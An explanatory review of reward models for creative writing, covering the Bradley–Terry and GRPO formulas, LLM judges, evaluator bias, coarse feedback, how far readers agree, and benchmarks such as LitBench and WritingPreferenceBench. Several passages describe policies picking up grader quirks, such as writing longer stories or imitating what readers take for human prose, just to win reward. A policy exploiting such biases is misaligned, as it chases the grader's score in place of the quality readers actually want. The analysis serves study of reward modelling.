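# Evaluator Bias and Coarse Feedback in Reward Models for Creative Writing

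## Why a story has no reference answer, and how writing is turned into a reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text, and developers use its scores to train a language model, called the policy. In creative writing, the score for a story or poem stands in for a reader's opinion. The policy writes several drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes writing like the high-scoring drafts more likely. At this stage the policy learns about good writing through these scores, so faults in the scoring affect what it learns. If the reward model has an evaluator bias, such as scoring stories higher merely for being long, training pushes the policy to write long stories. Feedback is coarse when a 2,000-word story receives a single score, because that score doesn't show which words earned it.

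Developers put up with such graders because fiction lacks the thing that makes training easy in other fields, a known right answer.

### One prompt, many good stories

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final number with a reference answer (a known correct answer). In programming, it can run the policy's code against tests. These rule-based checkers return only "correct" or "incorrect", but they are rarely wrong. *StoryAlign* (2026) credits them with much of the recent progress in both fields.

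A story has no reference answer to check it against. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of story comparisons from Reddit, points out that writers given the same prompt may produce different but equally valid stories. *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022), a survey of story generation, suggests that there may be infinitely many ways to make a story good.

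Researchers have tried to treat a human-written story as the reference answer, using metrics from translation and summarisation, where a good output has to resemble the reference. BLEU, the best known, counts how many of the candidate's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) explains that ROUGE instead emphasises how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Both work tolerably when the input determines the meaning of the output. A French sentence, for example, has a limited number of English translations, and they share most of their words.

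*UNION* (Guan and Huang, 2020) gives an example of a prompt that barely constrains the story, "Jack was at the bar." In the human reference, Jack finds a phone on the floor, answers it when it rings and returns it to the owner's friends. One machine-written continuation, in which Jack drinks too much, passes out and wakes up over a hundred dollars poorer, is sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.14. Another makes no sense but scores higher, at 0.20. In it, Jack gets drunk, hears from the bartender that it is time to leave, starts drinking, and comes back while the police arrive on the way home.

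Comparing meanings instead of exact words does not fix the problem. MoverScore does this, but on the same pair it still scores the muddled story higher (0.35) than the sensible one (0.27). The sensible story differs from the reference in its events as well as its wording, so any metric that measures resemblance will give it a low score. On 400 machine-written five-sentence stories, each rated by seven people, Guan and Huang found a correlation with human judgement of 0.03 for BLEU and 0.15 for MoverScore, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their own metric, a classifier trained to tell human stories from deliberately damaged copies, uses no reference and reached 0.37. *OpenMEVA* (2021) confirmed that metrics without references do better on stories, though even its best correlation was fairly low, and newer automatic metrics have not closed the gap with human judgement.

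The case against overlap metrics applies to open-ended writing and should not be extended to every task. *BLEUBERI* (2025) reports that on general instruction-following, plain BLEU with high-quality references agrees with human preferences about as well as strong reward models do. Policies trained with BLEU as the reward were competitive with policies trained on reward models. A plausible reason is that good answers to a factual question share names, terms and steps, while good stories written from the same prompt don't have to share anything.

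### A reference as a yardstick

A reference story can also set a standard of quality without the candidate having to resemble it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a grader this way in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They took 12 New Yorker stories, and machine-written stories on the same plots, from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced 14 yes-or-no tests of creative writing. The tests cover, for instance, whether the ending feels earned, whether the prose avoids clichés and whether each character is appropriately complex.

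For each test, a language model reads the candidate beside the New Yorker story and picks one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" (+2) to "significantly worse" (−2). It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, because a story's position tends to affect the model's verdict. The candidate passes if the two verdicts add up to −2 or more, so a story judged slightly worse on average still passes. The candidate's score is the number of tests it passes out of 14.

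With Claude 3.5 as evaluator, this procedure put 75% of story pairs in the same order as human experts did, compared with 64% for the same model with the original prompt and no reference. The gain is less reliable than it looks, because it amounts to four of the 36 pairs (three machine-written stories, and so three pairs, for each of 12 plots). Li and colleagues also chose the pass mark of −2 by searching for the value that worked best on these stories. With a pass mark of 0, the rank correlation with the experts drops from 0.49 to 0.30.

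The method gives the model a New Yorker story as a reference and tells it to analyse before rating, but most of the improvement seems achievable without the reference. Claude 3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.14 with neither, 0.42 with the reference alone, 0.45 with the instruction alone, and 0.49 with both. The reference therefore adds only 0.04 once the model analyses first. On a second collection of 50 texts, the full method made no real difference to GPT-4o, which went from 0.69 to 0.70, but it raised the weaker Qwen2-72B from 0.53 to 0.68.

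A reference story is useful for testing finished models on a small set of plots, but it is also much harder to use in training, where each of thousands of prompts would need its own excellent story. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if all the policy's drafts fall far below the reference, the grader rates them all "significantly worse" and cannot rank them.

### From preference pairs to a score

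Most training pipelines use judgments about which of two texts is better, because these are easier to collect. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a chosen text and a rejected text. Fein and colleagues derived 43,827 training pairs from readers' votes on Reddit. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, had professional screenwriters label more than 4,000 pairs. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) creates pairs without readers by removing some of the requirements from a writing prompt and using the reduced prompt to obtain the rejected text. This method is cheap, but a model trained on such pairs learns whether a text follows the prompt, which is only part of whether anyone would enjoy it.

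The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Suppose every text i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and the chance that a judge prefers text i to text j is

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number. So write each strength as p_i = e^(r_i), where r_i is an unrestricted score. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

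P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To get the scores, developers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. The result is a scalar reward model. During training it scores the chosen and the rejected text separately, and the training algorithm adjusts it to reduce the loss

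L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the chosen story scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives the reader's choice a probability of 69%. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 with the natural logarithm. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The larger loss comes with a stronger correction, which pushes the scores towards the right order.

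The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same loss as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. The basic loss also treats a reader's slight preference the same as a strong one. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the strength of preference, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing returns.

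Bradley–Terry's bigger assumption is that all texts can be ranked on a single scale of quality, with departures from that order treated as noise. If one group of readers loves spare prose and another loves ornament, the model can't represent both tastes, so it fits a compromise between them.

### Judges that answer in words

A grader does not need special training. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test for chat assistants. It tells the model to act as an impartial judge, compare two answers, give a short explanation and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. It also tells the model to disregard the order and length of the answers, presumably because both can bias its judgment, but nothing guarantees that a model follows these instructions.

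A generative reward model also gives its verdict as text, but developers have trained it for grading. Fein and colleagues made two kinds for stories. One outputs only a letter, A or B, for the better story. The other writes out its reasons before it picks, which it learned to do from explanations by GPT-4.1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes a similar division. Its answer-only models learn directly from the correct verdicts, while its reasoning models write freely and earn a reward when the verdict is correct. Lambert, like much of the literature, groups LLM judges and generative reward models together. The distinction is useful for fiction because the generative reward model has learned from examples of the preferences it is supposed to predict, while the LLM judge has only its instructions.

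Grading can also be pointwise, where the grader scores one text alone, or pairwise, where the grader picks the better of two. A scalar reward model is trained on pairs but scores texts one at a time. *UniCreative* (2026) argues for comparing stories directly, because a score such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous when nothing defines what an 8 is, and a grader's scores may drift. Asking which of two stories is better avoids the need for a fixed scale.

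Many training algorithms need a number for each draft, but a comparison produces only a winner. *RRC* (2026) describes the common conversion, in which the grader compares the draft with another response and the reward is the probability the grader assigns to the token naming the draft as the winner. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a method that compares all drafts for the same prompt with one another and uses each draft's share of wins as its reward. For eight drafts, this method requires 28 comparisons, or 56 if every pair appears in both orders, while pointwise grading requires eight scores.

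### From a score to a better writer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used way to train on such rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics, and story researchers have since taken it over with little change. For each prompt the policy writes a group of outputs, 64 of them in the original work. The grader assigns each output a reward r, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage:

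A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four drafts of a story score 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so their advantages are roughly 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The algorithm makes the words of the first two drafts more likely and those of the last two less likely, in proportion to these advantages. It also limits how much a single update can change the policy and penalises the policy for drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy.

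This suits scalar reward models well because their scores have no natural zero, and subtracting the group mean removes the need for one. But in the standard version of the formula, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a draft receives the same advantage, so the best draft's clumsy opening gets 1.37 along with its fine last line. If all the drafts tie, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

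Because of the division by the standard deviation, shrinking the gaps between the four scores to a tenth of their size leaves the advantages unchanged. When the drafts are about equally good, a tiny quirk in the grader can therefore move the policy as much as a real difference in quality would. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out.

*From Coarse to Fine* trains a scalar reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, then uses it to train a policy on 13,221 writing instructions drawn from records of real chatbot conversations. The policy writes several responses to each instruction, the reward model scores them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy.

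The main alternative starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs to make the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. Ordinary DPO uses pairs that are fixed in advance and often written by another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is a weakness because the policy's writing looks less and less like the texts in the pairs as training goes on.

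Online DPO replaces the fixed pairs with new ones. In the version that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the current policy writes two responses, an LLM picks the better one, the policy takes a DPO step on that pair, and the cycle repeats. In the *Hitchhiker's Guide* version, the policy writes several responses, a reward model scores them all, and the highest-scoring response is paired with the lowest. Both versions reintroduce a grader and its errors into training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that repeated training on one AI annotator can end in overfitting or degenerate output.

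Online DPO also discards most of the information the grader could have provided, because the policy learns only which text won, not by how much or why. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) objects to this and proposes training on the AI's numerical scores instead of its binary choices.

### Two separate faults

Evaluator bias is a grader's systematic tendency to reward a feature more than that feature adds to quality for human readers. Random mistakes, or noise, partly cancel over many examples, but a biased grader errs in the same direction every time, so the error accumulates during training. Readers may like some of the extra length in longer stories, so a grader that scores those stories higher is biased only to the extent that it overvalues length.

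Coarse feedback is a reward with few distinguishable values, or one value for a whole text, so it does not identify what was good or bad, or where. It can still be unbiased. An editor who reads two stories and only picks one gives coarse feedback, much like a mathematics checker that returns only correct or incorrect, but the editor is unbiased if the choices always match those of the intended readers. Detailed feedback can also be biased. For example, a judge might fill in a 14-item form and comment on every paragraph, but give extra credit on each item for ornate prose. Asking this judge for more detail would only make the policy learn its preference for ornate prose more efficiently.

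*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) provides some evidence, from general-purpose reward models, that accuracy and a wide spread of scores do not always go together in practice. In its experiments, the amount of reward policies gained during training correlated strongly with how widely the reward model's scores varied over the policy's outputs, while the reward model's accuracy alone was not a dependable guide. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still score them too closely for the policy to learn much.

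A single grader can be both biased and coarse. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written stories. Human raters gave the two sets nearly equal marks for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. An LLM judge gave the human stories 4.90 on average and every machine-written story 5.00. The gap in favour of the machine-written stories is a bias that the human raters did not share. The identical fives show coarseness where it does the most harm to training, because every draft in a GRPO group is machine-written.

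## How far human readers agree about good writing

The definition of evaluator bias rests on the assumption that human readers value something definite, which the grader gets wrong. If readers disagree about a story, there may be no single correct judgment for a reward model to learn. How much they disagree seems to depend on who they are, which stories they compare and who they think wrote them.

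### Experts with a checklist

Professional writers and teachers of writing agree moderately well when they answer specific questions. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with their 14 yes-or-no tests, which they call the Torrance Test of Creative Writing (TTCW). They named it after the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a psychological test that scores people on fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The 14 tests are based on criteria that eight creative writing experts proposed under those four headings.

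Ten other experts then applied the tests: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a Master of Fine Arts. They read stories in groups of four that shared a plot, one from the New Yorker and one each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Nobody told them who had written each story or how many were by models. Since length can sway evaluators, the researchers had the models expand their stories until each was within 200 words of the human one. Assessing one group took two hours or more. Three experts judged each group, which produced 2,016 verdicts, each with a written reason.

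The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of the tests, compared with 8.7% for GPT-3.5, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 30.0% for Claude 1.3. When the experts ranked each group by preference, they put the New Yorker story first 89% of the time. The models date from 2023, so the gap doesn't show how well current models write. The agreement figures are less dated because they describe the experts.

Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

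κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average over the 14 tests was 0.41. Given the pass rates, that implies two experts gave the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 55% by chance.

Agreement varied widely around the average. On whether a story was coherent and understandable, κ was only 0.27, so two experts agreed about 64% of the time, where coin tosses would have given 50%. On rhetorical complexity, κ was 0.66, or about 87% agreement. The experts probably found rhetorical complexity easier to judge, even though coherence sounds more objective, because the New Yorker and machine stories were further apart on it. The New Yorker stories nearly always passed the test for rhetorical complexity and the machine stories hardly ever did, whereas Claude's stories passed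 the test for coherence 55.6% of the time.

Experts often disagreed about which of the 14 tests a story passed, but they agreed more on how many it passed, with a correlation of 0.69 between their totals. Chakrabarty and colleagues recommend that one person apply all 14 tests to a story.

The 0.69 agreement among experts is probably too optimistic for reward modelling. A quarter of the stories had been published in the New Yorker and the rest were written by early chatbots, so much of the variation in the total scores came from a difference in quality that nearly every expert saw. In training, a reward model has to compare several drafts by the same policy. Experts would probably agree less about these drafts because they are much closer in quality.

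### Readers with different priorities

Ordinary readers sometimes reach the opposite verdict from experts. To find out why, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. Across the four datasets shown here, readers favoured the machine's text at rates ranging from 2% to 58%.

| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | Machine text favoured |
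| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68 business students | Average writers (film synopses) | A small fine-tuned model, BART-large | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron (film synopses) | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | New Yorker authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

These comparisons don't establish that lay readers like machine prose and experts do not, because the readers, the human writers and the models all change from row to row. The business students compared a small model with average writers, while the critics in the last row compared chatbots with New Yorker authors. The critics might also have preferred the small model to an average writer, and the students might also have preferred the New Yorker authors. Settling the question would require both kinds of reader to judge the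 same stories, and none of these datasets includes such a test.

Marco and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by inferring each reader's priorities. They described every text with 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, diversity of vocabulary, swings in emotion and how well a language model predicts the wording. For each reader, they trained a classifier that used the differences in these features between two texts to predict which one the reader had rated higher. They then grouped readers by how heavily their classifiers relied on each feature, without using information about who was an expert.

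The readers fell into two groups. One consisted mostly of lay readers, whose choices depended on sentence length, depth of subordinate clauses, vocabulary and readability. The machine texts this group favoured had elaborate sentences but were still easy to read. The other group included most of the critics and professional writers, and gave more weight to variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and the handling of emotion. The human stories this second group favoured were less cheerful on average, varied more in feeling, and had looser links from one sentence to the next. The literature students were spread across both groups.

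If these profiles are right, a reward model trained on crowd workers' choices would score prose by a different standard from one trained on critics' choices, and collecting more labels from the same crowd would not remove the difference.

A weakness of the method, though, is that each classifier used texts from only one dataset, so it can rely only on features that vary among those texts. Two readers with identical tastes could therefore have different profiles because they had read different collections. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their observational data cannot establish causes, and they recommend experiments that change one feature of a text while holding the others constant.

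### What readers believe about the author

A reader's opinion of a story also depends on who the reader thinks wrote it. In *Bot or not* (2026), a Villanova University study in the journal Judgment and Decision Making, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had each participant read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. They told half the participants that a human had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had actually written it. The published experiment had 1,682 participants, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026); an earlier preprint had 1,498.

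Readers rated the machine stories as better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also gave any story higher ratings when they believed a human had written it. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to machine stories that readers thought were written by humans.

In two further studies, 905 people read a story of each type and guessed where it came from, but did no better than chance. Those who said they knew about AI tended to do better, while those who said they were experts in fiction did not. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts had done much better with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, attributing over 80% of those stories to AI, although they more often mistook Claude's stories for an amateur's. The experts were judging older models, and they read each AI story beside a New Yorker story with the same plot.

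Six stories are a small sample for a general claim about machine fiction. The experiment had enough readers to measure the response to those six precisely, but readers might have preferred three other human stories to their machine counterparts. The finding about author labels is better supported, because the same texts appeared under both labels and other researchers have found the same penalty.

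PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them. The penalty appeared in both first- and third-person writing, and in stories about humans, animals, aliens and robots. Justin Berg, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that the team also tried humanising the AI and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the bias. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which readers found identical metaphors more meaningful when they believed the author was a famous poet rather than a computer program.

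Labelling a story as AI-generated may affect readers' ratings more than their behaviour. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 participants a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. Participants rated the story lower when it had the AI label, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay and work just as much to finish it. This held even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. A reward model trained on ratings could therefore learn a bias against AI-labelled writing that one trained on reading time would not.

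If readers know that a machine wrote both texts in a preference pair, they may mark both down by the same amount, which would leave their choice unchanged. But if they have to guess who wrote each text, they may prefer one because they think a human wrote it, and the reward model would then learn to reward whatever prompted the guess. The Villanova readers guessed no better than chance, so a policy trained on this reward could learn to write the way people imagine humans write.

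### The ceiling on a grader's accuracy

Disagreement among readers also limits how accurate a grader can appear. Suppose that for every pair of stories, each reader independently sides with the majority 80% of the time. Two readers agree if both side with the majority or both depart from it, so the chance that they agree is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68.

A grader that always picks the majority's choice would match the label of one randomly chosen reader per pair 80% of the time. No grader can do better without knowing who the reader is, because any other choice would match fewer readers. The highest possible static accuracy (how often a grader picks the human-preferred text on a fixed set of pairs) is therefore 80%, and a grader that reached 75% would be close to it.

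Such a grader would also predict a reader's choice better than another reader's own choice does, since two readers agree only 68% of the time. The grader has learned from many readers, whose individual differences from the majority tend to cancel out, so its higher accuracy doesn't mean it has better taste than people. A reward model can therefore be more reliable than any one of the readers whose choices it was trained on, but it will also learn any preference that most of them share, including a bad one.

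The ceiling rises if the test has better labels. When three readers judge each pair and the test uses their majority vote, the vote matches the wider majority with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

The same grader, unchanged, now scores about 90%. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many readers contributed to each label.

The calculation assumes that readers split 80–20 on every pair, but real pairs vary. Suppose half the pairs split 95–5 and the other half 65–35. The ceiling is still 80%, the average of 95% and 65%, but two readers now agree 72.5% of the time instead of 68%. Assuming that all pairs are alike and solving a² + (1 − a)² = 0.725 for the ceiling a would give about 84%, which is too high.

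The same correction applies to the TTCW experts. With their 73% agreement, a grader could also predict one expert's yes or no correctly at most about 84% of the time. The true limit is probably lower, because agreement varied widely from test to test.

The assumption that readers judge independently can also fail. Readers who can see one another's opinions, as voters on a site like Reddit often can, may agree more than they would if they judged alone. The ceiling measured on their labels would then be too high as well.

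### A grader for each reader

The ceiling also assumes that the grader has no information about whose choice it is predicting. How much that information could improve its accuracy depends on why readers disagree. If 80% of readers always prefer spare prose and 20% always prefer ornate prose, a grader with information about each reader's taste could predict every choice correctly. The information would not help if all readers had the same taste but each chose against it at random one time in five.

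Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, assumed that each expert's taste is stable and trained a judge to predict individual experts' verdicts. They used five of the 14 TTCW tests, three on originality and two on flexibility, because these seemed the most subjective. Three experts judged each of the 48 stories on all five tests, for a total of 720 verdicts.

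Their judge works in two stages. A first model takes the story, the question and a number identifying the expert, and scores how far it leans towards "yes". It then produces a second score with that expert's written explanation added to the input. The difference between the two, called the "curiosity score", measures how much the explanation changed the model's leaning. This model is also trained to predict which expert wrote the explanation. A second model predicts the expert's verdict from the story, the question and the curiosity score.

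The new judges, built on Qwen models of four sizes, reached a kappa of 0.36 to 0.43 with the experts, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for ordinary fine-tuned models that wrote out a verdict and an explanation. GPT-5, given one example from the same expert, had a correlation of 0.24 with the verdicts, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for the new judges. The new judges also did better on originality in thought, a question the models had not trained on, with a kappa of 0.40 to 0.51, compared with 0.02 to 0.24 for the fine-tuned models.

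These gains are large, but it is doubtful that they come from modelling individuals. The fine-tuned models also received the expert's number, so both methods were personalised and differed in the curiosity score and the training method. The expert numbers run only from 1 to 3, although ten experts took part, so "expert 2" may refer to different people for different stories.

A bigger worry is that the curiosity score, by definition, depends on the explanation the expert wrote to justify the verdict. If the expert called a story's ideas hackneyed, the explanation nearly reveals the verdict. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues describe the finished judge as computing the score from the story and the question, which does not fit their definition. If the judge did use the explanations at test time, the results are weak evidence of how it would do on a new story that no expert has explained.

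Even at face value, the judges' results do not clearly exceed the best a grader could do without considering who the reader is. On the same five tests, the experts' agreement with one another averages a kappa of 0.46. This is a slightly different kappa, for three raters instead of two, but it suggests that another expert would have predicted an expert's verdict about as well as the personalised judge did.

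Stable differences in taste may still be worth modelling, and Marco and colleagues' profiles give some reason to think they exist. In practice, it is hard to collect enough judgments from each reader. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts assessed an average of 3.6 groups each, or about 14 stories, at $80 a group, which is very little data for learning someone's taste. A cheaper compromise, which Marco and colleagues credit to Yuri Bizzoni and colleagues, is to average judgments within groups of similar readers. Critics' judgments would then train one grader and casual readers' judgments another, and the developer would have to decide whom the stories are for.

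## How well model graders predict human preferences

The simplest test of a grader is how often it agrees with people on texts they have already compared. For creative writing, the result depends heavily on which texts and which people are used. Fein and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on their LitBench pairs, and it picked the preferred story 71% of the time. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on the 1,200 English pairs in their WritingPreferenceBench, and it scored 49%, about the same as guessing.

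A third benchmark, StoryRMB, requires the grader to pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o did so 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The three results look contradictory mainly because each benchmark defines "human preference" differently.

### Votes on Reddit

LitBench consists of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to other users' prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. The raw votes don't reflect quality alone, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes, a small lead may be luck, and longer stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues therefore filtered the data in several steps.

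They first dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens. They then paired stories and kept a pair only if the gap in upvotes was at least 25% of the winner's total, so 14 votes against 10 qualifies but 13 against 10 does not. The winner also had to be the later story, so that its lead couldn't come from having had more time to gather votes.

Even a pair that passes these filters can have a doubtful label. If 24 votes fell at random on two equally popular stories, the split would be 14–10 or wider about 54% of the time. Large gaps between popular stories are much more reliable, but every pair counts equally toward the accuracy figure.

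In the pairs that remained, readers preferred the longer story 65.25% of the time, so a grader could have scored about 65% by always choosing it. To remove this shortcut, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 bins by difference in length and discarded pairs until the winners were shorter as often as they were longer. A grader that always chooses the longer story now scores about 50%. The drawback is that a grader now gains nothing by predicting when readers do prefer a longer story.

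The test set has 2,480 pairs, drawn from 3,543 stories that appeared in 2023 or later and average 550 words. The 43,827 training pairs come from earlier years, so the two sets don't overlap.

Fein and colleagues used ten language models as judges of the test pairs, showing each pair in both orders. For each model family, they tried several prompts on 500 training pairs and used the best one. Some of these prompts told the model to predict which story would get more upvotes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 73%. GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models scored 70% or 71%, while the small open models Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60% and 58%.

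Training on LitBench helped more than using a bigger model. A scalar reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 78% accuracy, about 20 points above the prompted Llama of that size. The answer-only generative reward model scored almost as high, but the reasoning version reached only 72%. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the top two trained models' 5-point lead over Claude is unlikely to be due to chance.

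Fairly simple features predict some of the votes. Fein and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a text's numerical representation into recognisable features, to find 32 features of the pairs. A linear model using only these features predicted the winner in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Detailed inner thoughts and self-referential storytelling raised a story's chances of winning, while long passages of world-building and a sustained focus on a first-person narrator lowered them. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline.

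LitBench's preference labels come from votes on one Reddit forum. In their 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-class, and they acknowledge that people also upvote for social reasons. A score of 78% on LitBench therefore measures how well a grader predicts this forum's votes, which reflect quality to an unknown degree.

Filtering the training data seems to have made the reward models more accurate. Fein and colleagues trained scalar reward models with 1 billion parameters on two less filtered datasets. The first dataset had 395,000 pairs but no rule about posting time, and the model trained on it levelled off at 65% accuracy. The second had 1.03 million pairs and the timing rule, but no length pruning. The model trained on it levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. Both did worse than the same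 kind of model trained on the much smaller LitBench set. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because the test pairs had passed through the same filters as the LitBench training pairs. A model that had learned to prefer long stories could gain nothing from that preference on a test with the length advantage removed.

General-purpose reward models have not caught up since. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reported LitBench scores of 57% to 70% for six open reward models. UltraRM-13B scored highest on LitBench but had the lowest average across the study's seven benchmarks, so a higher overall average did not mean a better score on fiction. Li and colleagues also trained two reward models on a broad mixture that included LitBench pairs, and these scored 66% and 70% on LitBench.

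### Scores from trained annotators

LitBench's stories are all by people, whereas WritingPreferenceBench contains only machine-written text. Ying and colleagues had 20 language models each write five responses to every prompt. An automatic screen then removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. The screen was meant to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect, which a grader can't detect by looking for mistakes.

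Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the responses from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 3 meant creative and fit to publish, and a 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. They span 51 categories, which include CVs, meeting minutes and product manuals as well as fiction and poetry.

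In the January 2026 version of the paper, four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% across the two languages, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. Individual scores varied widely, with Doubao-1.5-Pro at 68.7% in English and OpenAI's o3 at 42.0% in Chinese. Guessing would almost never score as low as 42% on 600 pairs, so o3 must have tended to prefer the texts that the annotators liked less.

Only one of the three reasoning generative reward models, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached the 81.8% that the paper's headline result attributes to the group, and it did so only in English (it scored 73.3% in Chinese). The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, no better than the best scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, at 62.6%. One model's high score is weak evidence that generative reward models as a class predict human preferences better.

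The results table also seems to contain a copying error. AceMath-7B, a reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, differ by exactly one point in the eighth, and have the same average of 46.8%. Two unrelated models would rarely match this closely, so one of the rows is probably wrong. Correcting it would not change the main result much. If the true average for that row were anywhere from 40% to 65%, the overall average for scalar models would be between 51.9% and 55.0%.

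A more serious problem is that the claim that graders are wildly unstable from genre to genre appears to rest on very few pairs. Ying and colleagues cite AceMath-7B, for example, which scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But 18.2% is 2 out of 11, and 61.5% is 8 out of 13. Nearly all the Chinese scores for poetry and scriptwriting are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that each of these genres has only 11 pairs. The paper gives a minimum of 20 pairs per category in each language, but 51 categories would then need at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, and there are only 600.

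In a genre with 11 pairs, one more correct choice raises the score by 9 points. A grader that chose at random would score 18.2% or lower, or 81.8% or higher, about 6.5% of the time. Across 21 models and two genres of this size, chance would produce two or three scores that extreme. A random grader's scores would have a standard deviation of about 10 points across the eight Chinese genres, based on the genre sizes that the scores imply. The paper reports standard deviations of 8.2 to 11.3 points for the scalar models, so the variation in their Chinese scores across genres may be entirely noise.

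The English genres are larger, so luck would account for a standard deviation of only about 7 points, but several judges have standard deviations above 12. Thirteen of the 14 judges also scored below 50% on English scriptwriting. This pattern is probably real, but judging by the scores, there were only about 23 pairs of scripts, and all the judges read the same ones. The low scores could be due to something odd about those scripts rather than a general weakness with the genre.

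The screening also did not make the texts equal in length. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at 962 and 792. A grader biased toward long texts would probably score somewhat above 50%, so length may have contributed to some of the better results.

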